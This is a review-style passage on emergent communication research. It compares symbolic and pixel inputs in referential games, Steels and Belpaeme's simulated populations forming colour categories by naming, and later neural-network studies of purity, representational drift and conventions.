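The messages divide where the input divides, between subject and predicate. Smith (2001) objected that in simulations of this kind, it is no coincidence that the emerging syntax mirrors meanings that already have a structure. Smith also objected that the speaker gives the learner the meaning along with the signal. This removes the problem, made famous by the philosopher W. V. Quine, of how a learner works out what a signal means. Seven of the 18 purely symbolic studies that Bailey and colleagues list use a reconstruction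 game, which still does something similar because training compares the receiver's answer with the sender's list of attributes.

Popescu-Belis and Batali acknowledge this difficulty in *Incremental simulations of the emergence of grammar*, saying it is often unclear how much knowledge the agents get at the start or from the way the experimenter encodes meaning. In the same year as Batali's simulations, Steels (1998) tried an alternative in *The origins of syntax in visually grounded robotic agents*, where two robotic heads watched scenes and described them to each other.

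*Social Transmission Favours Linguistic Generalization* builds on Batali's simulations and assumes that agents can already represent complex meanings. Many experimenters kept symbolic input when they switched to deep networks, including Mordatch and Abbeel in 2017 and later Ohmer and Kobrock, who used it to study how specific a name should be.

The 34 studies that Bailey and colleagues list show a shift towards images over time:

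| Years | Symbolic input only | Perceptual input only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021–2024 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

The move towards images is smaller than it looks, because programs often generate the images from discrete attributes. Bailey and colleagues examine 26 studies that used one popular measure of structure, and in 11 of them the perceptual input, mostly images, was generated this way. The agents in such a game see pixels, but their world may contain only eight colours. The count also depends on which studies one includes. Akkerman, Le and Alhama, in *Representational Biases in Emergent Communication in a Multi-Agent System*, say that existing work on referential games uses images almost exclusively.

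Bailey and colleagues warn that the field's reliance on small models and simple, often symbolic environments may limit how far its conclusions generalize. They repeat Chaabouni and colleagues' warning that a technique that gives codes more structure in a toy environment may have no effect in a realistic one, or even do harm.

### One game on attributes and on pixels

In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of referential game on both types of input. The sender saw only the target. The agents shared no weights and learned with REINFORCE from success or failure alone.

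The symbolic study used 463 concepts, such as cat, sofa and car. People had marked each concept for attributes like "has a tail" or "has wheels", so the agents received each concept as a list of 573 zeros and ones, with about 11 ones on average. The receiver chose among five candidates. The experimenters trained the agents on 363 concepts and kept 100 for testing.

For the pixel study, a program drew 4,000 pictures of single objects in eight colours and five shapes, with varying positions and floor colours. The encoder started untrained, so everything it learned came from the game's reward. There were four versions:

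- **Game A** had 19 distractors.
- **Game B** had one distractor.
- **Game C** also had one, but the target appeared in a different place in the receiver's picture.
- **Game D** was like C, with only five colours, so that colours and shapes were equally numerous.

To measure structure, the experimenters calculated how many single-symbol changes it would take to turn one object's message into another's, and how similar the two objects' attribute lists were, for every pair of objects. *Topographic similarity* is the rank correlation between these two measures, with the sign reversed. A value of 1 means more similar objects always get more similar messages, and 0 means there is no such tendency.

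| Game | Candidates | Different messages | Success in training | Success on new items | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, up to 2 symbols | 5 | 31 | 92.0% | 74.2% | 0.13 |
| Attributes, up to 5 symbols | 5 | 293 | 98.2% | 76.8% | 0.16 |
| Attributes, up to 10 symbols | 5 | 355 | 98.5% | 81.6% | 0.26 |
| Pixels, game A | 20 | 1,068 | 93.7% | 93.6% | 0.13 |
| Pixels, game B | 2 | 13 | 93.2% | 93.4% | 0.006 |
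| Pixels, game C | 2 | 8 | 86.0% | 85.7% | 0.07 |
| Pixels, game D | 2 | 5 | 90.4% | 89.9% | 0.06 |

The success rates of the two studies are not comparable, because a random guess is right 20% of the time with five candidates, 5% with twenty and 50% with two. The new items also differed, since the symbolic study used unfamiliar concepts and the pixel study used more pictures from the same small world.

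When messages could have at most two symbols, the symbolic agents used 31 messages for 363 concepts, or about 12 concepts per message. They won 92% of rounds and had little to gain from a finer code, because a pair would win about 94% if the sender used 31 messages equally often and the receiver understood them perfectly.

Longer messages showed some regularity. With up to ten symbols, messages for 32% of the mammals began with the same two symbols, and messages for 36% of the vehicles shared a different beginning. The experimenters then tested the agents on invented objects. Success fell to 47% when they drew each attribute independently at its usual frequency, which could produce a mouse-like animal with wheels, and to 43% when they drew all attributes with equal probability. An agent with a separate word for each attribute should cope with odd combinations, so these agents had presumably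 learned mostly which attributes go together.

Lazaridou and colleagues also looked at the messages of untrained pairs of networks with random weights. These pairs picked the target no better than chance, yet they still gave similar objects somewhat similar messages. Some of the structure in the code therefore required no communication. It came from the input list, because the networks tend to treat similar inputs alike.

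In game A, the pixel agents used the beginning of the message for the object's horizontal position and the end for its vertical position. This was a sensible choice because position narrowed down the target more than colour or shape did. The experimenters calculated how often a receiver would win with 20 candidates if it knew one attribute of the target perfectly and guessed among the candidates that matched. It would win 69% of rounds from a rough position, 37% from colour and 25% from shape. An experimenter who had given the agents lists of colours and shapes instead of pixels would have ruled out this code without noticing.

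Small changes to the game altered what the messages were about, while success stayed high. In game B, the 13 messages did not clearly match any attribute. In game C, where position was useless, the agents mainly communicated colour. In game D, they used exactly one message per colour and ignored shape.

The result of game D also fits the formula for one random distractor. Agents that use five symbols equally often should win with probability $1 - 1/(2 \times 5)$, or 90%, and these agents won 90% of the time. They would have won just as often with five messages for the five shapes, so the payoff doesn't explain why they chose colour.

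To find out why, the experimenters trained simple classifiers to read each attribute from the numbers that the sender's encoder produced. In game D, the classifiers were right 82% of the time for colour but only 47% for shape, where chance was 20%. Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that agents can communicate about an attribute only to the extent that their vision separates it from the others. But what the agents communicate may also affect what their vision learns to separate. In game A, classifiers could read shape from the same kind of encoder 90% of the time, so it could learn shape in some circumstances. The agents in game D had little incentive to learn shape once they were winning 90% of rounds with colour.

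Lazaridou and colleagues take the two studies as support for an older hypothesis that structured language is most likely to arise among agents that perceive the world as structured. The topographic similarity scores are weak evidence for this because they are low in both studies, game A's score matches that of the shortest symbolic game, and the studies differ in their objects and attribute lists as well as their input format. The better evidence is that the pixel agents easily switched from position to colour.

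Such changes also affected how the symbolic agents grouped concepts, even though their world was already divided into attributes. When the experimenters chose distractors that tend to appear with the target in real scenes, such as a sheep next to a goat, the agents stopped giving similar things the same message. With up to five symbols, the typical similarity of two concepts that shared a message fell from 0.43 to 0.17.

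### Keeping the content the same

Akkerman and colleagues presented a cleaner comparison at a conference in 2023. They arranged simple shapes from a set of 50 in two-by-two grids and gave each scene to the agents as either an image or a graph. In the graph, each node was a shape, and labelled links gave the shapes' relative positions, so both formats had the same content. The agents given graphs were more accurate and coped better as the number of distractors grew. The results were preliminary, and the short report gives no figures, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

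Conversely, Choi and colleagues applied Batali's method to raw pixels. Their images also showed eight colours and five shapes. The receiver saw one image and judged whether it showed the same kind of object as the sender's, regardless of position. When the program paired objects at random, the agents named only the colour. This strategy works well because it gives a wrong answer for only 4 of each object's 40 possible partners, those with the same colour but a different shape. Accuracy stayed between 90 and 92%.

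The experimenters then changed the pairs so that 20% had the same colour and different shapes, and 30% had the same shape and different colours. Accuracy rose to 98%, and the messages began to combine the two attributes. Among red objects, a box was *aaaa*, a cylinder *aaa*, a sphere *aa* and a capsule *a*, each followed by *c* or *e*. Boxes of some other colours began with *bbbbb* instead, so the code was not perfectly regular.

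In another run, Choi and colleagues withheld five combinations from training. When both agents saw the same unfamiliar object, the receiver recognised the match in 80 to 100% of trials, with ten trials per object. When only one agent saw an unfamiliar object, accuracy was 90 to 97%, but only one in 40 of these pairs was a match, so a receiver that always answered "different" would have scored 97.5%.

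These agents learned to separate colour from shape in pixels without being told which object had which colour. But the experimenters had used their own list of colours and shapes to choose the pairs and decide which answers were correct. The scoring, rather than the input, supplied the categories, much as labels do when an experimenter uses them to select distractors.

### The case for symbolic input

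One defence of starting with symbols is that human language may also build on concepts that already existed, as Akkerman and colleagues suggest. If so, a game about naming can reasonably begin with concepts. Someone can study grammar without first settling whether this is true of humans.

Symbolic input also allows exact measurement. To find out whether a code has a part for colour and a part for shape, a researcher has to know the colour and shape of every object. Bailey and colleagues report that most measures of structure need such a list. Only success on unfamiliar objects and topographic similarity have proved usable without one, and topographic similarity then needs a substitute for the list, such as the output of a vision network. If a code for photographs scores badly, the agents may have no system, or they may have one based on features that the experimenter didn't think of.

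The strongest argument for giving agents a world already split into symbols is probably the control it gives experimenters. Bailey and colleagues describe an experiment by Kottur and colleagues (2017) with 64 objects, made from three attributes with four values each. One agent questioned another about an object over several turns, one symbol at a time. When the answering agent had enough symbols for all 64 objects, the pair memorised the training objects and usually failed on new combinations. With only 12 symbols, one for each value, the answering agent used its memory of the conversation to give the same symbol different meanings at different turns. When the experimenters kept the vocabulary small and also erased this memory after each turn, most pairs settled on one symbol per value and could handle new combinations.

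Such a clear answer would be hard to get from photographs, because a failure could come from the vocabulary, the memory or the vision, and nobody could list all the objects in advance.

Giving agents attribute lists also reduces the computing they require, because they don't need a vision network. According to Bailey and colleagues, most of the interesting recent results came from models with fewer than six million parameters, a figure that includes games with images. Models of that size run on an ordinary desktop computer.

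### Which conclusions carry over

Results that depend only on the number of signals and how often the sender uses them, such as the success rate in game D, should carry over to perceptual input. The effect of distractors appears with both symbolic and perceptual input. Agents learn to mark the differences that help them win and often ignore the rest.

Findings about how agents combine signals are less certain to carry over to games with perceptual input. In one symbolic game that Bailey and colleagues review, agents whose codes had higher topographic similarity did much better on unfamiliar objects. Two later studies, which used the outputs of a pretrained vision network, found only a poor correlation between topographic similarity and performance on unfamiliar objects. This may be because similarity is hard to measure without a list of attributes. But even in some symbolic experiments, agents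 have handled new combinations with a code that seems to lack structure.

A second example is regularly replacing trained agents with new ones, which favors codes that are easy to learn. This raises topographic similarity in symbolic games, and Perkins found some evidence that it does so with images too. But in Perkins's experiments, higher topographic similarity sometimes went with lower success on unfamiliar objects.

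In a symbolic game, every agent receives the same 1 in the slot for red, so two agents can disagree about what to call red but not about whether an object is red. Because the agents share these categories from the start, the game can't show how agents form categories or whether communication helps them do so.

Replacing symbols with pixels doesn't solve this by itself. In a world with eight colours, the boundary between red and yellow can lie anywhere in the gap between them without affecting the score. To learn where agents put a boundary, and whether two agents put it in the same place, an experimenter needs inputs that fill the gap, such as a continuous range of colours.

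## Simulated populations that build colour categories by naming

In the late 1990s, Luc Steels and his students gave agents continuous input in the Talking Heads experiment. A population of up to 3,000 agents looked through movable cameras at geometric figures on a whiteboard and played referential games about them. Vision software measured properties such as each figure's size, brightness, colour and position. The agents divided the range of each property into finer and finer regions and used the coarse categories before the finer ones.

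Two agents could communicate successfully for a while even if they linked the same word to different categories. Steels and Belpaeme give the example of "babodo", which meant the rightmost object to one agent and a bluish green to another. Both agents pointed to the same object until they met a scene in which the rightmost object was a different colour. Steels and Belpaeme limited their own study to colour to concentrate on how naming and categorising affect each other.

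### What each agent starts with

The main experiment has 10 agents and 1,269 Munsell chips, the standard colour samples that anthropologists use to study colour words. For each chip, the agents receive a measurement of the light it reflects at every nanometre from 380 to 800. They all convert these 421 numbers in the same way into three coordinates: lightness, a position between red and green, and a position between yellow and blue. This space, called CIE L\*a\*b\*, is designed to make distances match the differences people see. In each game, the program draws four chips at least 50 units apart in this space and picks one as the target.

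The agents share the space from the start, but each has to build its own categories. It builds them from units that respond most strongly to one point $m$ and less to points further away:

$$z(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-m\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 10$, the response is 1 at the centre, 0.61 at a distance of 10 and 0.14 at a distance of 20. A category is a weighted sum of such units, and each chip goes to the category with the strongest response.

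If every category had one unit and all weights were equal, each chip would belong to the category with the nearest centre, and the partition would be a Voronoi tessellation. Unequal weights shift the boundaries but keep them flat. Categories with several units can have irregular shapes, so the agents' categories can be convex but don't have to be.

### From finding a category to naming it

An agent that learns alone plays the discrimination game, in which it looks for a category that fits the target and nothing else in the scene:

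1. The agent finds the category that responds most strongly to each of the four chips.
2. If no other chip falls in the target's category, the agent has succeeded. It raises the weights of that category's units, especially those close to the target.
3. If another chip does fall in it, the agent has failed. While its success rate is below 95%, it responds by creating a new category centred on the target. Above 95%, it adds a unit at the target to the existing category.
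4. After every game, all weights shrink slightly, so the agent gradually forgets categories that it doesn't use.

Naming involves a second agent. Steels and Belpaeme's guessing game is a referential game with three distractors. Both agents see the scene, but only the sender knows the target. The sender first plays a discrimination game, and the round fails if the sender finds no suitable category. Otherwise, the sender uses the word most strongly linked to the category, or makes one up from random syllables if the category has no word yet. Link strengths range from 0 to 1, and new links start at 0.5.

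The receiver takes the category with the strongest link to the word and points to the chip that excites this category most. If that chip is the target, both agents strengthen the link they used by 0.1 and weaken competing links by 0.1. If it isn't, both weaken the link they used by 0.1, and the sender points to the target. When the receiver doesn't know the word, the sender also points to the target, and the receiver links the word to a category that singles it out.

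A failed round can create a category. Suppose the target chip is orange and the scene also contains yellow, green and blue chips. The sender has a category for orange and sends its word for it, "wabo". The receiver has a single broad category for yellow and orange, centred on yellow, and links it to "wabo" with a strength of 0.5, so it points to the yellow chip.

The sender points to the orange chip, and the receiver's link between "wabo" and its broad category drops to 0.4. The receiver then plays a discrimination game with the orange chip as the target. It fails because its broad category also covers the yellow chip, so it creates a new category centred on this orange and links it to "wabo" at 0.5. The next time it receives "wabo", it uses the new category because that link is stronger. If it then picks the right chip, the new link rises to 0.6.

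The receiver now has a boundary between yellow and orange, as the sender does. The failed attempt at naming gave the receiver the category it lacked, so the agents didn't need to share a category before naming it. A successful round also raises the weights of the category's units, so categories that work in communication are more likely to survive. This is how Steels and Belpaeme answer the chicken-and-egg problem they raised about naming and categories.

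### What naming changed

Agents that learned alone reached almost 100% success in the discrimination game within 1,000 games. Categories created at random would have given about 26%. But the agents had divided the colours differently from one another.

To measure how differently, Steels and Belpaeme compare the agents' category sets in pairs. For agents $A$ and $A'$ with $|A|$ and $|A'|$ categories, the distance is

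$$D(A,A') = \frac{\sum_{c \in A} \min_{c' \in A'} d(c,c') + \sum_{c' \in A'} \min_{c \in A} d(c,c')}{|A|\,|A'|},$$

where $d(c,c')$ is the distance between two categories. Each category is matched with its closest counterpart in the other agent. The average of $D$ over pairs of agents is the *category variance*, which is zero if all agents have the same categories. It ignores words, so two agents with identical categories and different names for them still score zero.

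They ran five populations for each way of learning, changing only the random seed:

| How agents got their categories | Variance within a population | Variance between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 9.22–9.83 | 10.14–11.25 |
| Learning with naming | 0.30–0.55 | 3.83–6.08 |
| Genetic evolution, without naming | 0.05–0.40 | 3.67–6.26 |

The measure gives agents with more categories a lower score even if their categories match no better, because its numerator has $|A| + |A'|$ terms but its denominator is a product. Steels and Belpaeme therefore treat it as a relative measure. The ratio between the last two columns is a safer comparison. Averaged over the five populations, agents from different populations differed 12 times as much as agents from the same population when they had learned with naming, but only 1.1 times as much when they had learned alone.

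Even the factor of 1.1 probably isn't a real difference. When applied to a single population, the formula for comparing populations includes each agent's distance of zero from itself. With ten agents, this lowers the average by a tenth, which would account for most of the gap. Belonging to the same population seems to have made no difference to agents that never interacted, as expected.

With naming, communicative success reached about 90% after 10,000 games. It usually stays below 100% because two agents may give different names to a chip near the boundary between two categories.

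The differences between populations fit the theory, which allows several stable partitions for the same inputs and payoffs. Naming makes a population settle on one of them, but which one depends on chance. Agents that arrive later can learn the partition. In a population of five, Steels and Belpaeme regularly replaced one agent with a newcomer that had no categories or words. The agents kept succeeding at moderate replacement rates, but their success became unstable when one was replaced every 20 games.

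They also argue that agents can't learn their categories first and the words afterwards, because by then the categories would have diverged too much. The variance figures make this plausible but don't establish it, since agents with somewhat different categories can still pick out the same chip when the four chips are far apart in colour.

### Shared categories without naming

The last row of the table comes from runs in which agents neither learned nor communicated. Each agent's genes fixed its categories. The program scored every agent on 50 discrimination games, kept the better half and added one mutated copy of each survivor. A mutation could add or remove a whole category or a single unit within one. Agents in the same population ended up with nearly identical categories because the genes of successful agents spread.

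Common descent can also produce shared categories, so sharing them does not prove that agents communicated. Evolution is much slower than learning, however. When the experimenters added new colours to a small set, agents that learned alone adapted within about two dozen games, while evolving populations took about 20 generations. Steels and Belpaeme estimate that this would take a group of ten humans 400 years or more.

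In another set of runs, agents survived based on their success in the referential game. They inherited their categories but learned the words, and each population again converged on its own categories.

In a commentary published with the article, Westbury and Hollis suspect that the evolutionary set-up favoured convergence. Successful agents had fewer mutations, parents could live forever, and the population was so small that the first agent to have any success probably set the direction for everyone. Steels and Belpaeme agree that the model is about as simple as possible, but defend fitness-dependent mutation with a biological example and say that some parents must survive to pass on the words. The commentary gives reason to doubt that evolution would produce such complete agreement in larger, more realistic populations.

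### Colours from photographs

The Munsell chips have no natural clusters, which makes it hard for agents that learn alone to agree. An empiricist would expect agents to agree more if they learned from real-world colours. Steels and Belpaeme tested this with 25,000 pixels from photographs of animals, plants and landscapes, and another 25,000 from buildings, streets and other urban scenes. Both sets contain mostly dull colours and few strongly saturated ones. One group of agents learned from each set, and a third learned from randomly chosen chips. The agents in all three groups played discrimination games alone until they had an average of 11 categories.

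The agents agreed more on the photographs than on the random chips. Many of their categories clustered around grey, where the pixels were most common. But considerable differences remained, even between agents that saw the same kind of scene.

A standard clustering algorithm gave a similar result. Its categories varied about half as much for natural or urban colours as for random ones. The clusters also changed when the experimenters switched to CIE L\*u\*v\*, another colour space meant to match perceived differences. Small differences in perception can apparently lead to different categories when agents learn only from the statistics of their input.

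This is good evidence that the statistics of these photographs don't determine a single set of categories, but weaker evidence about people. Steels and Belpaeme acknowledge that an agent with a more realistic visual system and much more varied experience might do better. Each agent also drew its own random sample of pixels, so some of the disagreement may reflect limited experience.

### Is colour a fair test?

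Harnad's reply, *Language and the game of life*, gives several reasons why colour is unrepresentative of categories in general. Colour varies along only a few dimensions, people are born with senses that strongly favour certain ways of sorting it, and colours vary along a continuum. Most categories, unlike colours, can also be described in other words. One can explain "chair" in many ways to somebody who doesn't know the word, but not "red".

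The last difference matters most to Harnad, who thinks language evolved because it let people learn categories from descriptions instead of by trial and error. Telling someone which of four visible objects you mean is a minor use of language, and pointing would be enough.

Steels and Belpaeme answer that they weren't trying to explain how language evolved. They also say names are useful even when pointing is possible, since gestures are easy to misread and people may see a scene from different angles. They add that the same mechanism has worked in other domains, such as speech sounds and distinctions of time like past and future.

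But they concede a related point from another commentator, Hampton, that the world may constrain biological classes more than it constrains colours. Between any two colours there are intermediate ones, whereas few animals are intermediate between a dog and a horse. If agents learned biological classes on their own, they might agree much more than they do on colours, and naming would increase agreement less. Naming may therefore be unusually important for colour.

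Harnad also applies his distinction between telling things apart and identifying them. He argues that the discrimination game trains agents to compare things that are present together, but not to identify something that appears alone. Steels and Belpaeme reply that categorising always depends on a task and a context. For example, the word "yellow" doesn't help to distinguish one mushroom from the others if they are all yellow.

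The agents' networks assign every colour chip to a category whether or not other chips are present, but the game rewards only categories that distinguish the target chip from three others. Harnad would prefer the reward to depend on the consequences of mistaking one kind of thing for another, such as eating the wrong mushroom.

Edmond Wright objects to an earlier step, in which the program presents four separate chips, so the agents never have to decide what counts as one object. In this respect, their input resembles symbolic input. Steels and Belpaeme accept this and report that identifying separate objects was a major problem in their work with robots. Two robots with the same vision software often put an object's edges in different places because of the light or their viewing angle.

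### Agents with different eyes

Jameson, in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, objects to giving all agents exactly the same colour vision, based on a standard human observer. This choice fixes in advance how many dimensions colour has and which mixtures of light look identical. Agents with the vision of a honeybee or a turtle would sort the same light quite differently. Some people also see fewer dimensions of colour than others but use the same colour words, with varying success.

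In response, Steels and Belpaeme describe an experiment by their student Joris Bleys. He compared five populations of 20 agents with identical vision with five populations in which each agent's perception varied randomly, with a standard deviation of 10 on each coordinate. Communicative success developed similarly in both groups. The category variance was 3.18 with identical vision and 6.45 with varied vision.

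So agents can communicate well even if their categories don't match closely. Steels and Belpaeme use "sufficiently shared" to mean coordinated well enough for communication, not identical. The variance of 6.45 may even exaggerate the disagreement. If one agent perceives all chips as slightly redder than another does, its categories have different coordinates even when the two agents sort the chips identically. But the experiment only partly answers Jameson, because the random variation is small next to the 50 units that separated the chips in the original scenes, and it doesn't remove a whole dimension, as some forms of colour blindness do.

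Webster and Kay, in another commentary, point out that people show the opposite pattern to the simulations. Speakers of one language differ widely in which colour they consider the best example of a word, but the averages for different languages are fairly close. Steels and Belpaeme accept these findings and narrow their claim, expecting convergence among people who talk to each other repeatedly, such as a family or a team of architects, rather than among all speakers of a language. At the time, they had almost no data on whether such groups converge.

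### How children learn colour words

Vogt and Smith, in *Learning colour words is slow*, doubt that people learn the way these agents do. By one estimate, children need more than 1,000 trials to learn "red", "green" and "yellow". It is also widely accepted that adults seldom correct children's use of words. Vogt and Smith prefer cross-situational learning, in which a learner never finds out whether it understood correctly. It tracks which things tend to be present when it hears a word, and over many scenes the right meaning stands out.

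Vogt and Smith report simulations in which agents develop a shared vocabulary this way. The agents learn much more slowly than in the guessing game and agree less on which words to use. In unpublished runs, their categories also tended to vary much more. Vogt and Smith think the slower learning makes the model more realistic.

However, the guessing game may be slower than this contrast suggests. Two of the ten agents take part in each game, so each agent plays about 2,000 of the 10,000 games. This isn't obviously faster than a child learns, although the agents also have to invent the language they are learning.

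Steels and Belpaeme reply that the feedback in their game concerns the outcome, not the words. A mother who asks for a cookie and gets a doll will try again, whether or not she corrects her child's vocabulary. They also fear that if learning is slow, a shared language might never get started in noisy, realistic conditions. In their tests with robots, cross-situational learning produced categories too different for successful communication.

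Despite their disagreement, both sides found that agents' categories match less well without feedback, which supports the claim that feedback aligns them. It is still unclear how much of this feedback children get and how closely people's colour categories match.

### Populations after the colour study

*Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) places the colour study in a series of experiments that moved from purely symbolic to continuous input. In other experiments, agents developed vowel systems or words for spatial relations and actions. Puglisi and colleagues also studied colour in 2008, using a model called the category game.

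In *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions*, Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues (2024) present a method meant to let agents refer to anything they observe, without a central program coordinating the population. Their six experiments show how the method copes with problems including defective sensors, noisy observations and sensors not calibrated to match. These are engineering versions of Jameson's question about agents that perceive the world differently. Botoko Ekila and colleagues also present the method as suitable for agents that have to keep learning.

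A group that includes Botoko Ekila later applied similar ideas to neural networks in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, whose first author is Maxime Toquebiau. Each agent has one small network for objects and another for its 100 words, and uses both whether it is sending or receiving. The networks give every word $w$ a similarity to every object $e$. The sender favours words with a high score

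$$\delta(w) = \mathrm{sim}(e_t, w) - \max_{j \neq t} \mathrm{sim}(e_j, w),$$

where $e_t$ is the target and the other $e_j$ are distractors. (Training uses a smooth approximation of the maximum.) A word with a similarity of 5 to the target and 4 to the closest distractor scores 1, while a word with similarities of 3 and 0 scores 3. The sender prefers the second word, although the first fits the target better. This turns the discrimination game's yes-or-no test into a matter of degree.

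The sender learns by reward from successful rounds. The receiver finds out what the target was and adjusts its networks in two ways, so that it will be more likely to pick that target on receiving the word and more likely to use the same word itself. Toquebiau and colleagues call the second adjustment imitation. They compared the full method with a version without imitation and with one in which half the agents always send and the other half always receive. The table gives success and coherence (how often two agents choose the same word) for populations of ten after two million rounds:

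| Scene | Version | Success | Coherence | Words that make up 95% of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 colours | Full method | 99.1% | 93.2% | 9 |
| 3 colours | No imitation | 99.5% | 76.5% | 21 |
| 3 colours | Fixed roles | 97.4% | 5.8% | 30 |
| 10 faces | Full method | 97.4% | 82.7% | 36 |
| 10 faces | No imitation | 98.6% | 68.4% | 77 |
| 10 faces | Fixed roles | 88.5% | 13.8% | 62 |

With fixed roles, the receivers learned a separate code for each sender, so the senders had no reason to agree. Adding imitation to this version raised coherence on faces only from 13.8% to 18.9%. Feedback about success therefore isn't enough to give a population one language. Swapping roles and using the same knowledge in both also matters. Steels and Belpaeme's agents did this too, and their results may depend on it.

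Unlike category variance, coherence depends on names. The 30 words in the fixed-role colour game could be six private names from each of the five senders. The low coherence score shows that the senders didn't share a vocabulary, but not whether they shared categories.

Agents in large populations agreed about as well as those in small ones. In a game with photographs of everyday objects, coherence stayed between 91% and 92% for populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 after the same number of rounds per agent, while success fell from 99% to 96%. A shared language was also easier for newcomers to learn. In the colour game, a new agent needed about 10,000 rounds to understand a population that had trained without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 for one that had trained with strong imitation.

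All agents in these games receive the same numbers for the same object. For faces, the numbers come from a pretrained vision network called DINOv2, so the agents share a highly developed visual representation before they exchange any words. The words they developed for faces matched combinations of attributes. One word was associated with smiling, young, blond-haired people, and another with older, grey-haired men.

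### Categories that change with the scene

Because the sender takes the distractors into account, it can use different words for the same face in different scenes. A test with only ten words shows that it does. Suppose that each face had one fixed word, and that the population used all ten words equally often. Ten randomly chosen faces would then have about 6.5 different words between them, since

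$$10\,(1 - 0.9^{10}) \approx 6.5.$$

If the senders sorted the faces into ten fixed groups, the agents would win at most 65% of rounds, because the receiver can be right about only one face per word. Toquebiau and colleagues found that they won 76%, so the senders must have adapted their words to the scene.

In Hill and Xue's 2026 model, described in *Learning context-dependent categorization through a cooperative game*, objects are points in a multidimensional space. An agent labels a point by comparing it with neighbouring points in a way that explicitly depends on the context. The agents come to agree on a shared scheme by naming targets for each other. Hill and Xue measure how well the agents agree with each other and with a standard colour scheme.

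In such a model, an orange chip may count as "red" next to a yellow chip and as "yellow" next to a red one. Two agents must therefore agree on how the boundary moves with context as well as where it lies. Category variance in effect compares their categories one chip at a time, so it would miss part of what they share.

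## Neural networks that see images: when a signal names a kind of object

A signal names a kind of object, such as dogs, if the sender uses it for that kind whatever else is in the scene, and rarely for other kinds. Agents can win without such signals, because a code that compares the target with the distractor also works. The 2016 game of Lazaridou and colleagues, in which the sender sees two photographs and sends one symbol, shows how easily the two kinds of code can be confused.

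### Purity and the two-symbol sender

Lazaridou and colleagues built two types of sender. The "agnostic" sender is a general-purpose network that receives the numbers for the target followed by those for the distractor. The "informed" sender uses small filters to combine the two pictures one number at a time, which favours comparing them feature by feature.

Their purity score for the match between symbols and human categories is

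$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_c n_{kc},$$

where $N$ is the number of objects and $n_{kc}$ is the number of objects from category $c$ for which the sender used symbol $k$ most often. If a symbol's objects are cow, horse, dog, rifle and chair, its most common category is mammals, and three of the five count as correct.

The last column of the table shows roughly how often agents could win if the sender always gave a particular photograph the same symbol and used its symbols equally often. It comes from the formula for one random distractor, $1 - 1/(2K)$.

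| Sender | Symbols available | Symbols used | Success | Purity | Highest success with fixed symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 100 | 58 | 100% | 46% | 99% |
| Informed | 100 | 38 | 100% | 41% | 99% |
| Informed | 10 | 10 | 100% | 32–35% | 95% |
| Agnostic | 10 or 100 | 2 | 99% | 19–21% | 75% |

The symbol that the two-symbol senders chose for a photograph must have depended on the picture next to it, because these agents won 99% of rounds. With a fixed division into living and non-living things, they could have won only about 75%, since the symbol for "living" doesn't help when both pictures show animals. Perhaps one symbol meant something like "the more animal-like of the two", which would look like a living/non-living division when averaged over many rounds. The informed senders with ten symbols also did better than a fixed code could.

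A purity of 46% should be judged against the purity of a random assignment, but the published figures for this comparison are inconsistent. The paper lists 27 points for the best sender and describes this as purity minus chance, which would put chance at 19%. For the two-symbol senders, the same subtraction puts chance at 4 to 6%, but purity can't be below 5% with 20 categories, since the largest category must contain at least a twentieth of the objects. The results for another version of the game imply chance levels of 16% for two symbols and 24% for 43. Those levels fit the first set of results only if the listed figures are the chance levels themselves. The best sender's 46% should therefore probably be compared with 27%, which makes the result weaker but still clearly above chance.

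### Categories that came with the encoder

Some of that purity may come from the agents' image encoder, VGG, which was trained on human labels from ImageNet, the same collection that supplied the game's photographs. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) found in *How agents see things* that VGG's outputs for two pictures of the same concept were 1.94 standard deviations more similar than those for the average pair. A sender that simply gave similar inputs the same symbol would therefore reach a respectable purity, largely because of the human labels in VGG's training.

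Lazaridou and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the sender switched at random between playing the game and learning the human names of 100 kinds of object. Purity rose to 70%. When the target was one of the named kinds, the sender used the right name 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance.

The names, which the sender had learned outside the game, also helped somewhat with pictures of other things. In a follow-up, people saw two pictures and the sender's word, and picked the picture that seemed more closely related to the word. They chose the target 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although few of the pictures showed anything the sender had learned to name. For a picture of the sea, the sender produced "dolphin", and all ten participants chose correctly.

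### Agents that can communicate about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni reran the informed-sender game from 100 random starting points. They expected the agents to preserve the similarities in VGG's output, because the two pictures always showed different concepts and VGG already separated these well.

To test this, they used *representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience. They calculated how similar each pair of test pictures was in the sender's internal representation, then did the same for the receiver. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of similarities. It is 1 if both agents rank the pairs in the same order. The method can compare representations that have different numbers of dimensions.

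In the 96 successful runs, the sender and receiver came to represent the pictures in almost the same way, with a similarity score of 0.98, but their representations scored only 0.33 with the VGG input. In the four failed runs, the agents scored only 0.39 with each other, while the sender stayed closer to the input, at 0.58.

During this drift, pictures of the same concept became less alike to the agents, with their similarity falling from 1.94 to 0.57 standard deviations above average. Two avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 for the sender, while the similarity of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. If the agents had only stopped representing differences they didn't need, such as those between one dog and another, pictures of the same concept would have become more alike. Instead, playing the game eroded the human categories that VGG had supplied.

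Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise, drawing every number from a normal distribution. They did this with agents from the original game and from a variant in which the receiver sees different pictures of the same two concepts. The table shows how often the best pair from each game won:

| Training game | Same pictures | Different pictures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
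| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Guessing would win 50% of the time. A comparative code explains how the agents could do better without any objects to recognise. If a symbol means that the target has the larger value on some feature, the receiver only has to check which of its two inputs has the larger value on that feature. This works for any two lists of numbers.

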